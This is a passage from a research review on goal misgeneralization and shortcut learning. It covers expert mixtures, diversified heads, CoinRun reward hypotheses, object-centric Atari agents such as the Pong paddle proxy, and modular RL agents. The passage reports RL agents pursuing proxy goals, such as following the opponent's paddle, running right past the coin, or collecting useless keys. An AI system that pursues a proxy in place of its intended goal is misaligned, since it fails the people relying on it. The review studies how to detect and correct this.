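| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 86.2% | 88.1% | 87.3% | 90.9% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 72.2% | 74.2% | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 42.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 49.3% |
| DomainNet (six image styles) | 47.3% | 48.7% | 47.8% | 48.6% |

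The experts helped on every benchmark, usually by a few points. The 2022 design used about as much computation per image as the undivided transformer, but it had roughly 34 million parameters compared with 22 million, so extra capacity may explain part of its gain. Its largest gain, on the wildlife cameras, mostly made up for a weakness of transformers, since an older convolutional network scored 47.2% on that benchmark.

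The choice between a convolutional network and a transformer can also matter more than dividing the network into experts. Li and colleagues trained models only on DomainNet's paintings and tested them on the other five styles. The convolutional network averaged 27.0% accuracy, the transformer without experts 31.4% and the transformer with experts 31.9%.

### Which part of the method produced the gain

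A common approach to domain shift is alignment, which trains the network to give each class the same distribution of internal features in every domain. Alignment tends to remove a feature that identifies dogs only in photographs, because its distribution would differ between domains. Nguyen and colleagues argue that alignment across all domains removes too much. Within each expert, their method aligns a class between two domains more strongly when the router sends that expert images of the class from both domains. Three further penalties make the router favor fewer experts for each image, spread images more evenly among the experts, and make the experts' outputs differ more. These three are the specialization penalties in the next table, which combines two sets of results for the same six-expert network on PACS.

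| | No specialization penalties | With specialization penalties |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 89.1% | 86.9% |
| Alignment guided by the router | 88.6% | 90.9% |

The plain mixture scored 89.1%. Forcing its experts to specialize, without alignment, lowered accuracy by about two points, barely above the undivided transformer. Alignment alone did not help either. Accuracy improved only when the two were combined, and the alignment required every training image to be labeled with its domain. When the researchers kept the specialization penalties but aligned all domains equally, accuracy was 87.1%.

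The comparison between the plain mixture and the undivided transformer is less reliable, because the transformer's scores are identical to those Li and colleagues published in 2022 and so may come from a different training setup.

The method also risks using features in domains where they don't apply. The central example in its theory has four domains. In the first two, feature A gives the right answer and feature B is noise, while in the other two the roles are reversed. Aligning all four domains would mean discarding at least one feature, but two experts can keep both. Yet a feature that predicts the answer in some domains and fails in others is close to being a shortcut. The design deliberately keeps such features and relies on the router to select each one only where it applies, which nothing guarantees it will do in a new domain.

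In one test, Nguyen and colleagues used colour as a known shortcut. They labelled handwritten digits as below five or not, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limits a classifier that uses only shape to about 75% accuracy. The training domains differed in how the digits were rotated and how closely colour matched the label. In the test domain, colour was useless for predicting the label. The total number of training images stayed the same regardless of the number of domains.

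With three training domains, the mixture scored 50.8%, about the same as guessing, and so did CORAL, a standard method that aligns all domains. With five, the mixture reached 57.1% and CORAL still scored about 51%. With nine, the mixture reached 75.3% and CORAL reached 72.0%. More varied data raised accuracy by more than 20 points for both methods, while the gap between them was never much more than six points. The experts did not learn to use shape until the training domains gave enough evidence against colour.

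### What experts and routers respond to

Li and colleagues used pictures of birds with labelled body parts, some redrawn in three artistic styles, to learn what their experts did. In one example, a single expert processed the wings, beak and tail, another the legs, and two the background. This divides the work by visual content rather than by domain. It does not separate causes from shortcuts, because the rest of the network still receives the background experts' output and can use it to classify the bird.

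Experts can do nearly the same thing even when the routing pattern is neat. Nguyen and colleagues passed the same OfficeHome images through all the experts and measured the similarity of their outputs, where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction. The average was 0.92 in the 2022 design and 0.01 in the new one. More than half of the experts in the older design and 38% in the new one went almost unused, which is a form of module collapse. The new router's choices followed object class more closely, but an expert for dogs can still rely on both the shape of a dog and the grass behind it.

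In *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024) added a set of experts to the last stage of BERT, an older language model, for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data for that task, one sentence usually follows from the other when the two share many words, so the model can use word overlap as a shortcut. HANS, a separate test, contains pairs for which this rule fails and can be used to examine how the model routes unfamiliar inputs to its experts.

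A penalty in training pushed the router to send different inputs to different experts, but it did not directly require the experts to give different answers. The researchers measured how much the router's choices overlapped between inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.02 on familiar sentence pairs but 0.63 on HANS, where one or a few experts received most of the weight. It also rose from 0.003 to 0.33 in a test of paraphrases.

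Engineers could use this change to detect shifted inputs without labels. But in a third task, checking claims against evidence, the overlap fell on the shifted data, from 0.14 to under 0.09. Some concentration is also unrelated to novelty, because a few experts usually dominated even when the researchers selected familiar claims containing a telltale phrase such as "at least". The router seems to group inputs that share an obvious feature rather than detect that the feature has stopped being reliable.

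### Components trained to disagree

Components trained only to give right answers may all learn the same shortcut. Diversification methods penalize similarity between components so that they learn different ways to fit the data, and then select one to use.

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2022) trains a collection of models and penalizes them if their gradients point in similar directions. Each gradient measures how the output would change with each feature, so models with similar gradients rely on similar features. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (DivDis; Lee, Yao and Finn, 2023) trains one network with several output heads and penalizes the mutual information between the heads' predictions on additional, unlabelled data.

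The earlier two-feature example shows why that unlabelled data can matter. The core feature has strength 1 and the proxy has strength 3, so any weights with w_c + 3w_p = 1 fit the training data. A model that uses only the core has weights (1, 0), and one that uses only the proxy has (0, 1/3). Their gradients are at right angles, as a penalty on similar gradients would want. But so are the gradients of this pair:

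model A: w_c = 0.4, w_p = 0.2

model B: w_c = −0.2, w_p = 0.4

Both models fit the training data, since 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and −0.2 + 1.2 = 1. Of all the pairs at right angles, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights, so training that also favours small weights would tend towards it. If the proxy reverses, model A outputs 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and model B outputs −0.2 − 1.2 = −1.4, which are both wrong. Although the models differ, both rely more on the proxy than on the core.

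If we add unlabelled examples in which the two features vary independently, each positive half the time, models A and B both follow the sign of the proxy on every example. Their predictions therefore have one bit of mutual information, the maximum for a two-way choice. The predictions of the core-only and proxy-only models have none, so a penalty on mutual information would penalize the first pair but not the second. This penalty could not help in the original CoinRun levels, because two heads that both fit the reward have to agree there.

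Even with the right pair of heads, the unlabelled examples do not show which head follows the intended feature, so either someone has to choose or the system has to act without that information.

### Combining experts pessimistically

Honda and colleagues chose to act without knowing. Their system does not select an expert at test time. For each possible answer, it finds the lowest probability that any expert gives, and it then picks the answer for which this lowest figure is highest:

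answer = argmax_y min_k p_k(y)

where p_k(y) is the probability that expert k gives to answer y. This is the best choice if the true weights of the experts are unknown and might be the worst possible.

Suppose nine experts give a 0.8 probability that two sentences are paraphrases and a tenth gives 0.1. The average is 0.73, so averaging their predictions gives "yes". The pessimistic rule instead picks the answer whose lowest probability is higher. The lowest is 0.1 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", so it picks "no". Letting one confident dissenter overrule the other nine helps if they share a shortcut that has failed, but hurts if the dissenter is wrong.

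The results show both effects. They are averages over five training runs, and the gains varied considerably between runs.

| System | Inference, familiar | Inference, shifted (HANS) | Paraphrase, familiar | Paraphrase, shifted (PAWS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.4% | 55.2% | 91.5% | 36.7% |
| With experts, router's own weights | 84.4% | 59.4% | 91.4% | 34.9% |
| With experts, equal weights | 83.0% | 63.6% | 89.1% | 47.0% |
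| With experts, pessimistic rule | 81.0% | 67.2% | 83.8% | 55.7% |

Adding experts made little difference when the router set their weights. Most of the improvement came from changing how the system combined the experts' answers. That change lowered scores on familiar data by three to eight points. It still depended on having separate experts, since an undivided model has no separate answers to combine. Without the penalty on the router, the pessimistic rule reached only 60.7% on HANS.

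This design is the section's clearest case of separate components reducing reliance on shortcuts without extra information, because neither training nor tuning used any shifted data. Performance was still poor. Deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases is a two-way choice, so 55.7% is not far above guessing.

### Two reward hypotheses in CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea directly on goal misgeneralization, using a proprietary algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Its separate components are hypotheses about the reward, and the agent's network need not have any internal modules.

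The researchers first trained a standard agent as Langosco and colleagues had, then tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin at random positions. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple policy that chose at random among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The standard agent's small lead may reflect only its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

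The ACE agent began with the same kind of training levels, and the algorithm recorded which situations had brought a reward. Each record held the last two images, to capture movement, and a bar whose shade of grey encoded the agent's action. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving rewards. It moved mostly to the right and saved the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these new images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

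A cautious version of the agent pursued the average of the two candidate rewards. For the other version, a person could compare two pictures, each showing a situation that one of the candidates scored highly, and pick the one that showed the intended goal. This choice supplies one bit of information. This version then trained on the chosen reward for another 100,000 time steps, in levels with randomly placed coins.

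| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Information about the new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rightward policy | 55.50% | None |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | None |
| Cautious ACE agent | 65.42% | Unlabelled images |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% | Unlabelled images and one bit |

The final ACE agent scored higher and also behaved differently. In the level where the standard agent stayed at the wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. In another level, the standard agent did not approach a group of monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin in front of them.

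The cautious version added 6.29 points over the standard agent, and the human choice added another 6.28. The first gain required two separate hypotheses and unlabelled images from the new levels, where the hypotheses disagree. The second came from human information about the goal. Because the hypotheses were kept separate, one comparison of two pictures could provide that information in place of rewards in many levels.

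It is harder to say how much the separation itself contributed, because Armstrong and colleagues did not test a single reward model with the same images and a similar amount of human input. They also did not train an agent on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining misses reflect a wrong goal rather than a lack of skill. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers cannot remove its parts one at a time, as Nguyen and colleagues did with theirs.

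CoinRun is also a favourable case because it has one obvious proxy and a picture can show how the two goals differ. With eight candidates, the person would need at least three bits of information to choose one, and the intended goal would still have to be among them. Averaging the candidates works best when an agent can satisfy them together. If they conflict, the average may favour whichever goal is easier to reach, which could again be the proxy.

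## Do agents that see separate objects and relations pursue the right goal?

The ACE algorithm kept its hypotheses about the reward separate but did not divide the agent's own network. In an object-centric agent, one part of the network identifies objects and their properties, and another uses that list instead of raw pixels to decide what to do. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) compared such agents with ordinary ones on a game that turned out to contain a proxy goal. This is the closest available comparison of modular and ordinary agents on a proxy-goal problem, although the two kinds of agent differed in more than their modularity.

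### Three stages from image to move

The researchers call their agents SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. Each move is the result of three functions applied in turn:

move = ρ(μ(ω(recent images)))

The object extractor, ω, lists each object in the images with its type, size, colour, orientation, and position now and one step earlier. The relation extractor, μ, uses formulas that people wrote in advance to calculate values such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. The action selector, ρ, picks the move. It starts as a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. After training, the researchers convert it into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. In a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away.

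Engineers can train each stage separately. The extractor could learn from labelled images, without any reward. Delfosse and colleagues instead read the objects from the game's memory with a tool called OCAtari. The relation formulas have no parameters to train. The reward therefore shaped only the action selector, so the agent acquired any goal it had in that one small module, which received clean and separate inputs.

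On nine Atari games, the object-based agents roughly matched or beat ordinary agents with convolutional networks. When the researchers hid 5% of the objects at random and blurred the positions by a few pixels, a version with a neural action selector still learned comparable policies on every game except Kangaroo.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the score is the difference in points, from −21 to 21. The object-based agents averaged 17.2 and the ordinary ones 16.4, both above a human's 14.6. But the decision tree showed that the object-based agent chose its moves by the vertical distance between its paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

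The game's program makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded positions every ten frames. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the steadier signal.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how good a proxy this is. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall and moves over a range of 156 pixels. If the ball's height is spread evenly over that range, its standard deviation is 156/√12, or about 45 pixels. With a correlation of 0.996, the best linear estimate of the ball's height from the opponent's paddle has a typical error of

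45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

The agent's paddle extends 8 pixels either side of its center, so an agent that watched only the opponent would usually be in the right place. The correlation covers the ball's whole flight, not just the moment it reaches the agent, so the true error could be larger or smaller.

To check what the tree suggested, the researchers hid the opponent while it kept playing. Both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. Nobody had suspected a problem with the ordinary agents, because their saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a network's output, looked sensible. The maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, but they could not show that the network was using one paddle to decide where to put the other.

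Delfosse and colleagues describe this as goal misalignment. It could also be a shortcut in perception, where an agent whose goal is to return the ball uses the opponent to estimate where the ball is. The hidden-opponent test can't distinguish between the two, and random-level play looks more like a capability failure than the competent pursuit of another goal. A second altered version, in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, is more informative because an agent that follows the opponent can still do so, and will miss the ball.

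### Seeing the fault and correcting it

Representing objects separately did not prevent the agent from learning the proxy. The action selector received the ball and the opponent as distinct entries, but it relied on the wrong one because doing so barely hurt performance in training.

The design did make the problem visible, though this depended on the readable tree as well as the separate objects. Without the relation formulas, agents with a neural action selector did noticeably worse on only one of the nine games, since a network can compute distances itself, while agents with trees did worse on six. The relation stage therefore does little to restrict what a network can learn, and its main value is keeping the tree short enough to read.

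The design also made the problem easy to correct. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent without it. The new agent scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play with the opponent hidden, by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach. But to make this correction, a person had to read the tree, recognize that the opponent was the wrong thing to follow, and judge that the agent could play without seeing the opponent.

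The modular design was most useful for finding the fault and less essential for repairing it. Once someone knows what to remove, an ordinary agent can benefit too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which ordinary agents did as well as usual when they trained on the altered games. Delfosse and colleagues also found that agents did not rely on the opponent, even with it still on the list, when they were trained with an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball.

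The same kind of repair in CoinRun, deleting the wall from the agent's list of objects, would not rule out the proxy of moving right. A Pong agent has to see the opponent to follow it, but a CoinRun agent can keep moving right without seeing anything, like the fixed rightward policy that Armstrong and colleagues used as a baseline.

### Faults in the reward

The same experiments included a game with the wrong reward. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the way can earn more points. Neither the ordinary agents nor the unguided object-based agents completed the level. This is mainly reward misspecification by the definitions used so far, because the reward encourages agents to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys.

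Dividing the agent into stages did not solve this, but it made a better reward easy to write. The researchers used the object positions to reward the kangaroo for climbing and for walking the right way along each floor. The guided agent completed the level every time and scored 4,050 points, against 2,777 for the unguided agents. Misspecification may not fully explain the unguided agents' behavior, because they missed a strategy that was better even by the game's own scoring.

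Human guidance can also be misspecified. Delfosse and colleagues wanted their agent in the skiing game to ski between the next two flags, so they first rewarded it for its position relative to those flags. The agent learned to stop between them, and they had to add a reward for speed before it would ski the course.

### Easier versions of familiar games

Pong is only one game, and its proxy was found partly by luck. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues looked for shortcuts more systematically in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They built HackAtari, a set of more than 224 variations on over 33 Atari games, by overwriting values in each game's memory. Most variations make a game easier or change only its appearance. If an agent does worse on an easier game, extra difficulty can't be the reason.

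The researchers tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games, without further training. They also recruited about 130 people. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. People improved on 13 of the 15 games they were tested on. They did slightly worse on one, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a new maze.

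Ordinary agents mostly did much worse. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When all the cars stood still, the score of an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, fell from 31 to about 8. In Kangaroo without monkeys or falling coconuts, it fell from 13,525 to 0. In Pong with an opponent that stops, it fell from 18 to −15. To compare games with different scales, the study subtracts the score of random play:

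change = [(modified − random) − (original − random)] / |original − random|

Here each "random" score comes from the same version of the game as the score beside it. If random play scores −20.7 in both versions of Pong, the change is (5.7 − 38.7)/38.7, or about −85%. The most robust ordinary agent, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, still lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games. But its Pong score only fell from 9 to 6, so an undivided network can evidently avoid relying on this proxy, at least partly.

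Object-centric agents adapted better overall. SCoBots had the smallest average loss of any agent, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected the object-centric agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses.

These scores show that agents are brittle, but not how often the cause is a wrong goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted an episode as goal misgeneralization only if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. If it died or got stuck on the way, they counted a failure of capability. The Atari study has no such count. An agent that fails to move its chicken across an empty road may be pursuing some other goal, or it may be unable to cross in the changed game. The zero in Kangaroo may have occurred because the agent had learned to punch monkeys and had nothing to do once they were gone, even though rescuing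 the joey still earned points. If so, a badly specified reward in training led to a misgeneralized goal in the new version.

### Hiding everything except the objects

The comparisons so far mix the effect of separate objects with the effect of a different network. The masking study by Blüml and colleagues comes nearer to a matched test. Its agents keep the convolutional network and training of the ordinary agent and still receive an image, but a filter hides everything outside the boxes around detected objects. The study compares four kinds of mask:

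- Object masks keep each object's appearance.
- Binary masks replace every object with a white box.
- Class masks give each type of object its own shade.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate layer of the image.

The researchers also trained an agent on a plain list of objects. The table gives Pong scores over three training runs. In the third column, the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random.

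| Input | Normal Pong | Opponent stops | Opponent stops, some actions repeated | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 21 | −4.4 | −7.1 | Not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20.0 | 12.1 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | 16.9 | 21 |
| List of objects | 21 | −21.0 | −19.3 | −20.9 |

All the masks reduced reliance on the opponent, even though it stayed visible in training. They therefore prevented some goal misgeneralization without anyone having to identify the proxy. But the benefit does not seem to come from keeping objects apart. The list separates them most completely and did worst of all. Planes separate objects by type while binary masks draw them all in the same white, yet the two had similar scores when the opponent stopped. Results for both varied widely, from about zero to 20, so the ranking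 of the masks is uncertain.

Blüml and colleagues suggest that the cause is the convolutional network's bias toward nearby things. At the moment that matters, the ball touches the agent's paddle, while the opponent is on the far side of the screen. An agent that reads a list lacks this bias. The ordinary agent had the same kind of network and still fell to −4.4, so removing the background must matter too. The study did not test these causes separately.

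The masks were less successful elsewhere. Each cell in the next table gives the score on the original game followed by the score on the altered one, all without repeated actions.

| Change | Ordinary image | Object masks | Binary masks | List of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, players' colours changed | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 100 → 100 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball redder | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 49 → 47 |
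| River Raid, new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 30 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 | 1,697 → 73 |
| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 3,934 → 3,063 |

The first three changes are visual and the last three alter the gameplay. Discarding colour protects an agent from colour changes, much as removing the opponent protects it from changes in the opponent. But discarding colour doesn't protect it when the objects behave differently.

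Masking made the agents more fragile on the straight river, where the agents with masks lost about two thirds of their score and the ordinary agent lost about 15%. The masks hide the river, so those agents had to learn its course by playing, and what they had learned was wrong once the course changed. A filter between perception and action can remove a shortcut, but it can also remove the evidence an agent needs to notice a change.

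### Positions relative to the player

A list of objects can also be brittle because of how it expresses positions. Most object-centric agents receive coordinates measured from a corner of the screen. A treasure five pixels to the player's right then has different coordinates depending on where the player is, so the agent has to learn the same response many times. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) subtract the position and velocity of a chosen object, usually the player, from those of every object.

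They trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested them, without retraining, on HackAtari variations and on versions with the whole scene shifted. Each test covered 10 of the games. The table shows the share of performance the agents lost.

| Agent | HackAtari variations | Shifted scene |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 7% | 88% |
| List, simple network, screen coordinates | 62% | 44% |
| List, simple network, relative coordinates | 7% | 5% |
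| List, transformer, screen coordinates | 30% | 50% |
| List, transformer, relative coordinates | 4% | About 1% |

The two transformer agents have the same network and training settings, so the coordinates account for the difference between them. With screen coordinates, agents given either kind of list did worse on the variations than agents given ordinary images. This fits poorly with the 2025 study, in which object-centric agents generally adapted better than ordinary ones. The studies use different games, variations and measures of loss, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But the newer result shows that separating objects is not enough to make an agent robust.

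The relative version also depends on human knowledge, because the researchers choose the reference object by hand for each game. In a game of tag with distracting objects, the agent caught its target 22.4 times per episode when positions were measured from the player, 1.8 times with screen coordinates, and 0.7 times when positions were measured from a randomly moving distractor.

Relative positions would not remove the proxy in Pong, because the SCoBot was misled by a quantity that was already relative, the vertical distance between the two paddles. A list of positions measured from the player's paddle includes that distance directly, along with the distance to the ball.

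### Models of cause and effect

In Pong, an agent could in principle do better if it knew that the ball's movement causes the opponent's, not the reverse. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) accept in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that reasoning about objects does not break the correlation between the two movements, and propose COMET, a method that extracts the game's causal rules.

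COMET first finds which values in the game's memory determine each visible property. It might find that the ball's height equals one stored value minus 14. It then searches for the simplest equation that predicts how that value changes, such as adding a second value at every step. It does the same for the second value, and continues until no new values appear. A language model then labels the values, and would call the second one the ball's vertical speed.

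The researchers applied COMET, a tool for finding causes, to Pong and Freeway, using one human-played episode of about 8,000 steps for each game. It recovered most of the rules correctly, including the counters that make some cars in Freeway move only every third or fourth frame. But in Pong it equated the opponent's speed with the ball's speed. Much as the agents had, it settled on a simple correlation instead of the true rule, which is that the opponent moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above. The correlation was simpler than the rule and fitted nearly all the data.

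Dillies and colleagues propose two remedies. COMET could change the ball's speed to see whether the opponent follows, which would distinguish between the rules, or a language model could use outside knowledge to choose the more plausible one. They had not yet built either remedy into COMET or trained any agents on the extracted models, so there is no evidence yet that such models improve an agent's goals.

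### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to compare modular and monolithic agents of the same size on CoinRun, the cheese maze or a similar test of goals. The CoinRun experiments by Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues did not vary the network's modularity. In the Pong experiment, the object-based and ordinary agents differed in the type and size of their networks, their learning rates and their access to colour. The masking study controlled for most of these differences, but it varied the input to an undivided network.

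A direct test would train both designs on levels where the coin is always at the end, using the same training algorithm and equal numbers of parameters. It would then move the coin and count separately how often each agent gets it, runs past it to the end, or fails on the way. Without a separate count of failures, it could be hard to tell whether a modular agent had become more skilful or had learned a better goal. The test would also need many training runs, because the learned goal can vary with the random seed.

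Such tests have become much faster to run. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly and choose whether agents see images or lists of objects. On a single graphics processor, an agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour from images, or in under 17 minutes from lists. In tests on 15 of the games, agents trained on the originals again mostly did worse on modified versions.

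## What happens when an agent's goals, value estimates and skills are separate parts?

An agent that receives a list of objects still has a part that decides what to do with them. Designers can also divide that part into separate components for judging situations, choosing moves, carrying out skills and setting subgoals. If the goal is then contained in one component, engineers might be able to inspect or replace it. The CoinRun agents were already partly divided in this way, and Langosco and colleagues tested the two halves separately.

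### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agents learned with PPO, an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy. The critic takes the same screen as input and estimates how much reward is still to come.

The researchers compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's output, and these maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

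They then made the end wall passable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. An actor that sought what the critic valued would have stopped at the wall or turned back after passing through it, because the critic's estimate typically peaked when the agent was just left of the wall. The actor's proxy was therefore moving right, while the critic's was being at the wall.

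Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases in the actor and critic. These plausibly differ because the two parts do different jobs. The critic has to predict how soon the reward will arrive, and in training the wall comes into view only when the coin is close. The actor only needs to choose a direction, and moving right is nearly always correct, whether or not the wall is in view.

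The two parts were only partly separate, because each was a small network on top of one large convolutional network that they shared. They therefore learned different proxies from the same visual features. The study did not include agents with fully separate networks, so it is unclear whether more separation would have widened the disagreement.

### Why a correct critic would not be enough

Langosco and colleagues add that an agent could misgeneralize its goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. The way actor-critic training uses the critic explains why. After each move, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic expected. In its simplest form, the comparison is

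δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for the move, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after it, and γ is a discount factor, 0.999 in these experiments. A positive δ makes the move more likely in future, and a negative δ makes it less likely. PPO combines several such steps.

Suppose, as an illustration that is not in the paper, that a flat level has a coin d steps to the right, worth 10, and that the critic is exactly right about the best possible outcome. Then V(s) = 10γ^(d−1). A step to the right gives δ = 0, because the critic expected it. A step to the left gives

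δ = −10γ^(d−1)(1 − γ²)

which is about −0.02 when the coin is 50 steps away. Training therefore discourages moves to the left. But if the coin is on the right in every training level, an actor that heads right and an actor that heads for the coin receive exactly the same corrections. The critic's estimates depend on the coin, but nothing forces the actor's moves to depend on it.

After training, the actor picks moves without using the critic's output. An agent that misses a coin in mid-level would miss it even if the critic's value estimate correctly reflected the loss of the coin.

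The critic would matter more in an agent that plans. It would use a world model to simulate several possible moves and pick the one that leads to the critic's highest estimate, so the critic's goal would directly control what the agent does. With the critic that Langosco and colleagues found, this agent would probably go to the wall and stay there instead of running past it, but it would still miss the coin.

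### Means pursued as ends

An agent can also come to pursue something that was useful only as a step towards its goal. In Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests task, an agent in a maze collected keys by touching them. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, but collecting a key earned nothing. With K keys and C chests, the agent could open at most min(K, C) chests.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless.

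The agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although this delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner, and left chests unopened.

A hierarchical agent might have one module for fetching keys, another for opening chests and a third for choosing between them. Designers often train a skill by rewarding it for reaching its subgoal, so fetching keys would be the first module's intended goal. This is harmless if the chooser stops selecting that module once the agent has enough keys. But the chooser would have trained only in mazes where keys were scarce, and could learn to have the agent fetch every available key, just as a monolithic agent did. Engineers could at least see from a record of which skill the agent was using that the fault lay in the choice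 of skill.

### Modules that compete

Researchers have built many reinforcement learning agents out of modules, but they have mostly tested how well the agents perform. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019) describes a network whose memory consists of several modules, each with its own state and weights. At every step, each module divides its attention between the real input and a blank one. The modules that attend least to the blank input become active and update their states, while the rest keep their states unchanged. Active modules can also read the states of all the others.

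In one experiment, researchers trained networks to control a simulated running robot by imitating an expert, then disturbed the robot's joints. The table gives the average reward, with an ordinary recurrent network (an LSTM) for comparison.

| Network | Normal robot | Disturbed joints |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | 5,400 | 2,500 |
| Six modules, three active at a time | 5,300 | 3,800 |
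| Six modules, all active | 5,500 | 2,700 |
| Six modules, no attention to select their input | 5,400 | 3,200 |

The divided network did only slightly better than the ordinary one when all six modules were active, and the difference was within the margin of error. Most of the benefit depended on activating only some modules at a time, so separate weights alone were not enough to produce it.

A grid-world task in the same paper comes closer to testing goals. The agent had to fetch a particular object from among distractors, some of a kind it had never seen. The modular agent succeeded much more often than the ordinary one, but the success rate counts fetching the wrong object and failing to find any as the same failure. On Atari games, the researchers compared only scores. Modules raised the score in Demon Attack from about 26,000 to 230,000 and cut it in Kangaroo from 13,000 to 1,800. We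 can't infer the agent's goal from either result, particularly in Kangaroo, where punching monkeys can score more points than rescuing the joey.

The design also leaves the final choice of action to a single policy, which all the modules feed. According to the paper, a shared output stage can fail in a new environment even if the modules before it generalize. A goal could be misgeneralized in that stage no matter how well the memory is divided.

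*Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) divides the policy itself into several small policies, called primitives, with no controller above them. Each primitive pays a cost L_k for the information it uses about the current situation. The costs also determine which primitive acts, through the weights

α_k = exp(L_k) / Σ_j exp(L_j)

and primitive k receives the share α_k of any reward. If two primitives have costs of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and they divide a reward of 10 into 7.3 and 2.7. A primitive gains by using information only where this helps to earn reward, so different primitives tend to specialize in different situations.

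The researchers first trained a four-legged robot to walk in an open space. They then trained it further in a maze, where each episode had a goal drawn at random from 3 or 10 places.

| Agent | Reached the goal, 3 places | Reached the goal, 10 places |
|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 11% | 4% |
| Option-critic (learned skills) | 18% | 7% |
| Shared skills with a learned controller (MLSH) | 32% | 5% |
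| Primitives with a controller | 21% | 11% |
| Competing primitives | 68% | 40% |

This is a large gain in competence, but the table does not record where the robot went when it failed. Competition between the primitives could even cause misgeneralization in a new way. The primitive that uses the most information about the situation takes control, and it may not be the one that serves the intended goal. In CoinRun, a primitive that responded to the coin and one that responded to the wall could earn the same reward throughout training. In a new level, the agent's behaviour would depend on which of them responded more strongly. Without a controller, an engineer would also have no single part to inspect for the goal.

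### Modules for targets and needs

Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton (2022), in *Modular Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neural Composition*, came closer to giving a goal its own module. They built 64 grid-world tasks from three ingredients: the colour of the target to reach, the kind of object in the way, and the effects of the agent's actions. Each ingredient had four variants, and the agent had four modules per ingredient. For each task, it chained together one module per ingredient. Each module received only the input about its ingredient and the output of the module before it.

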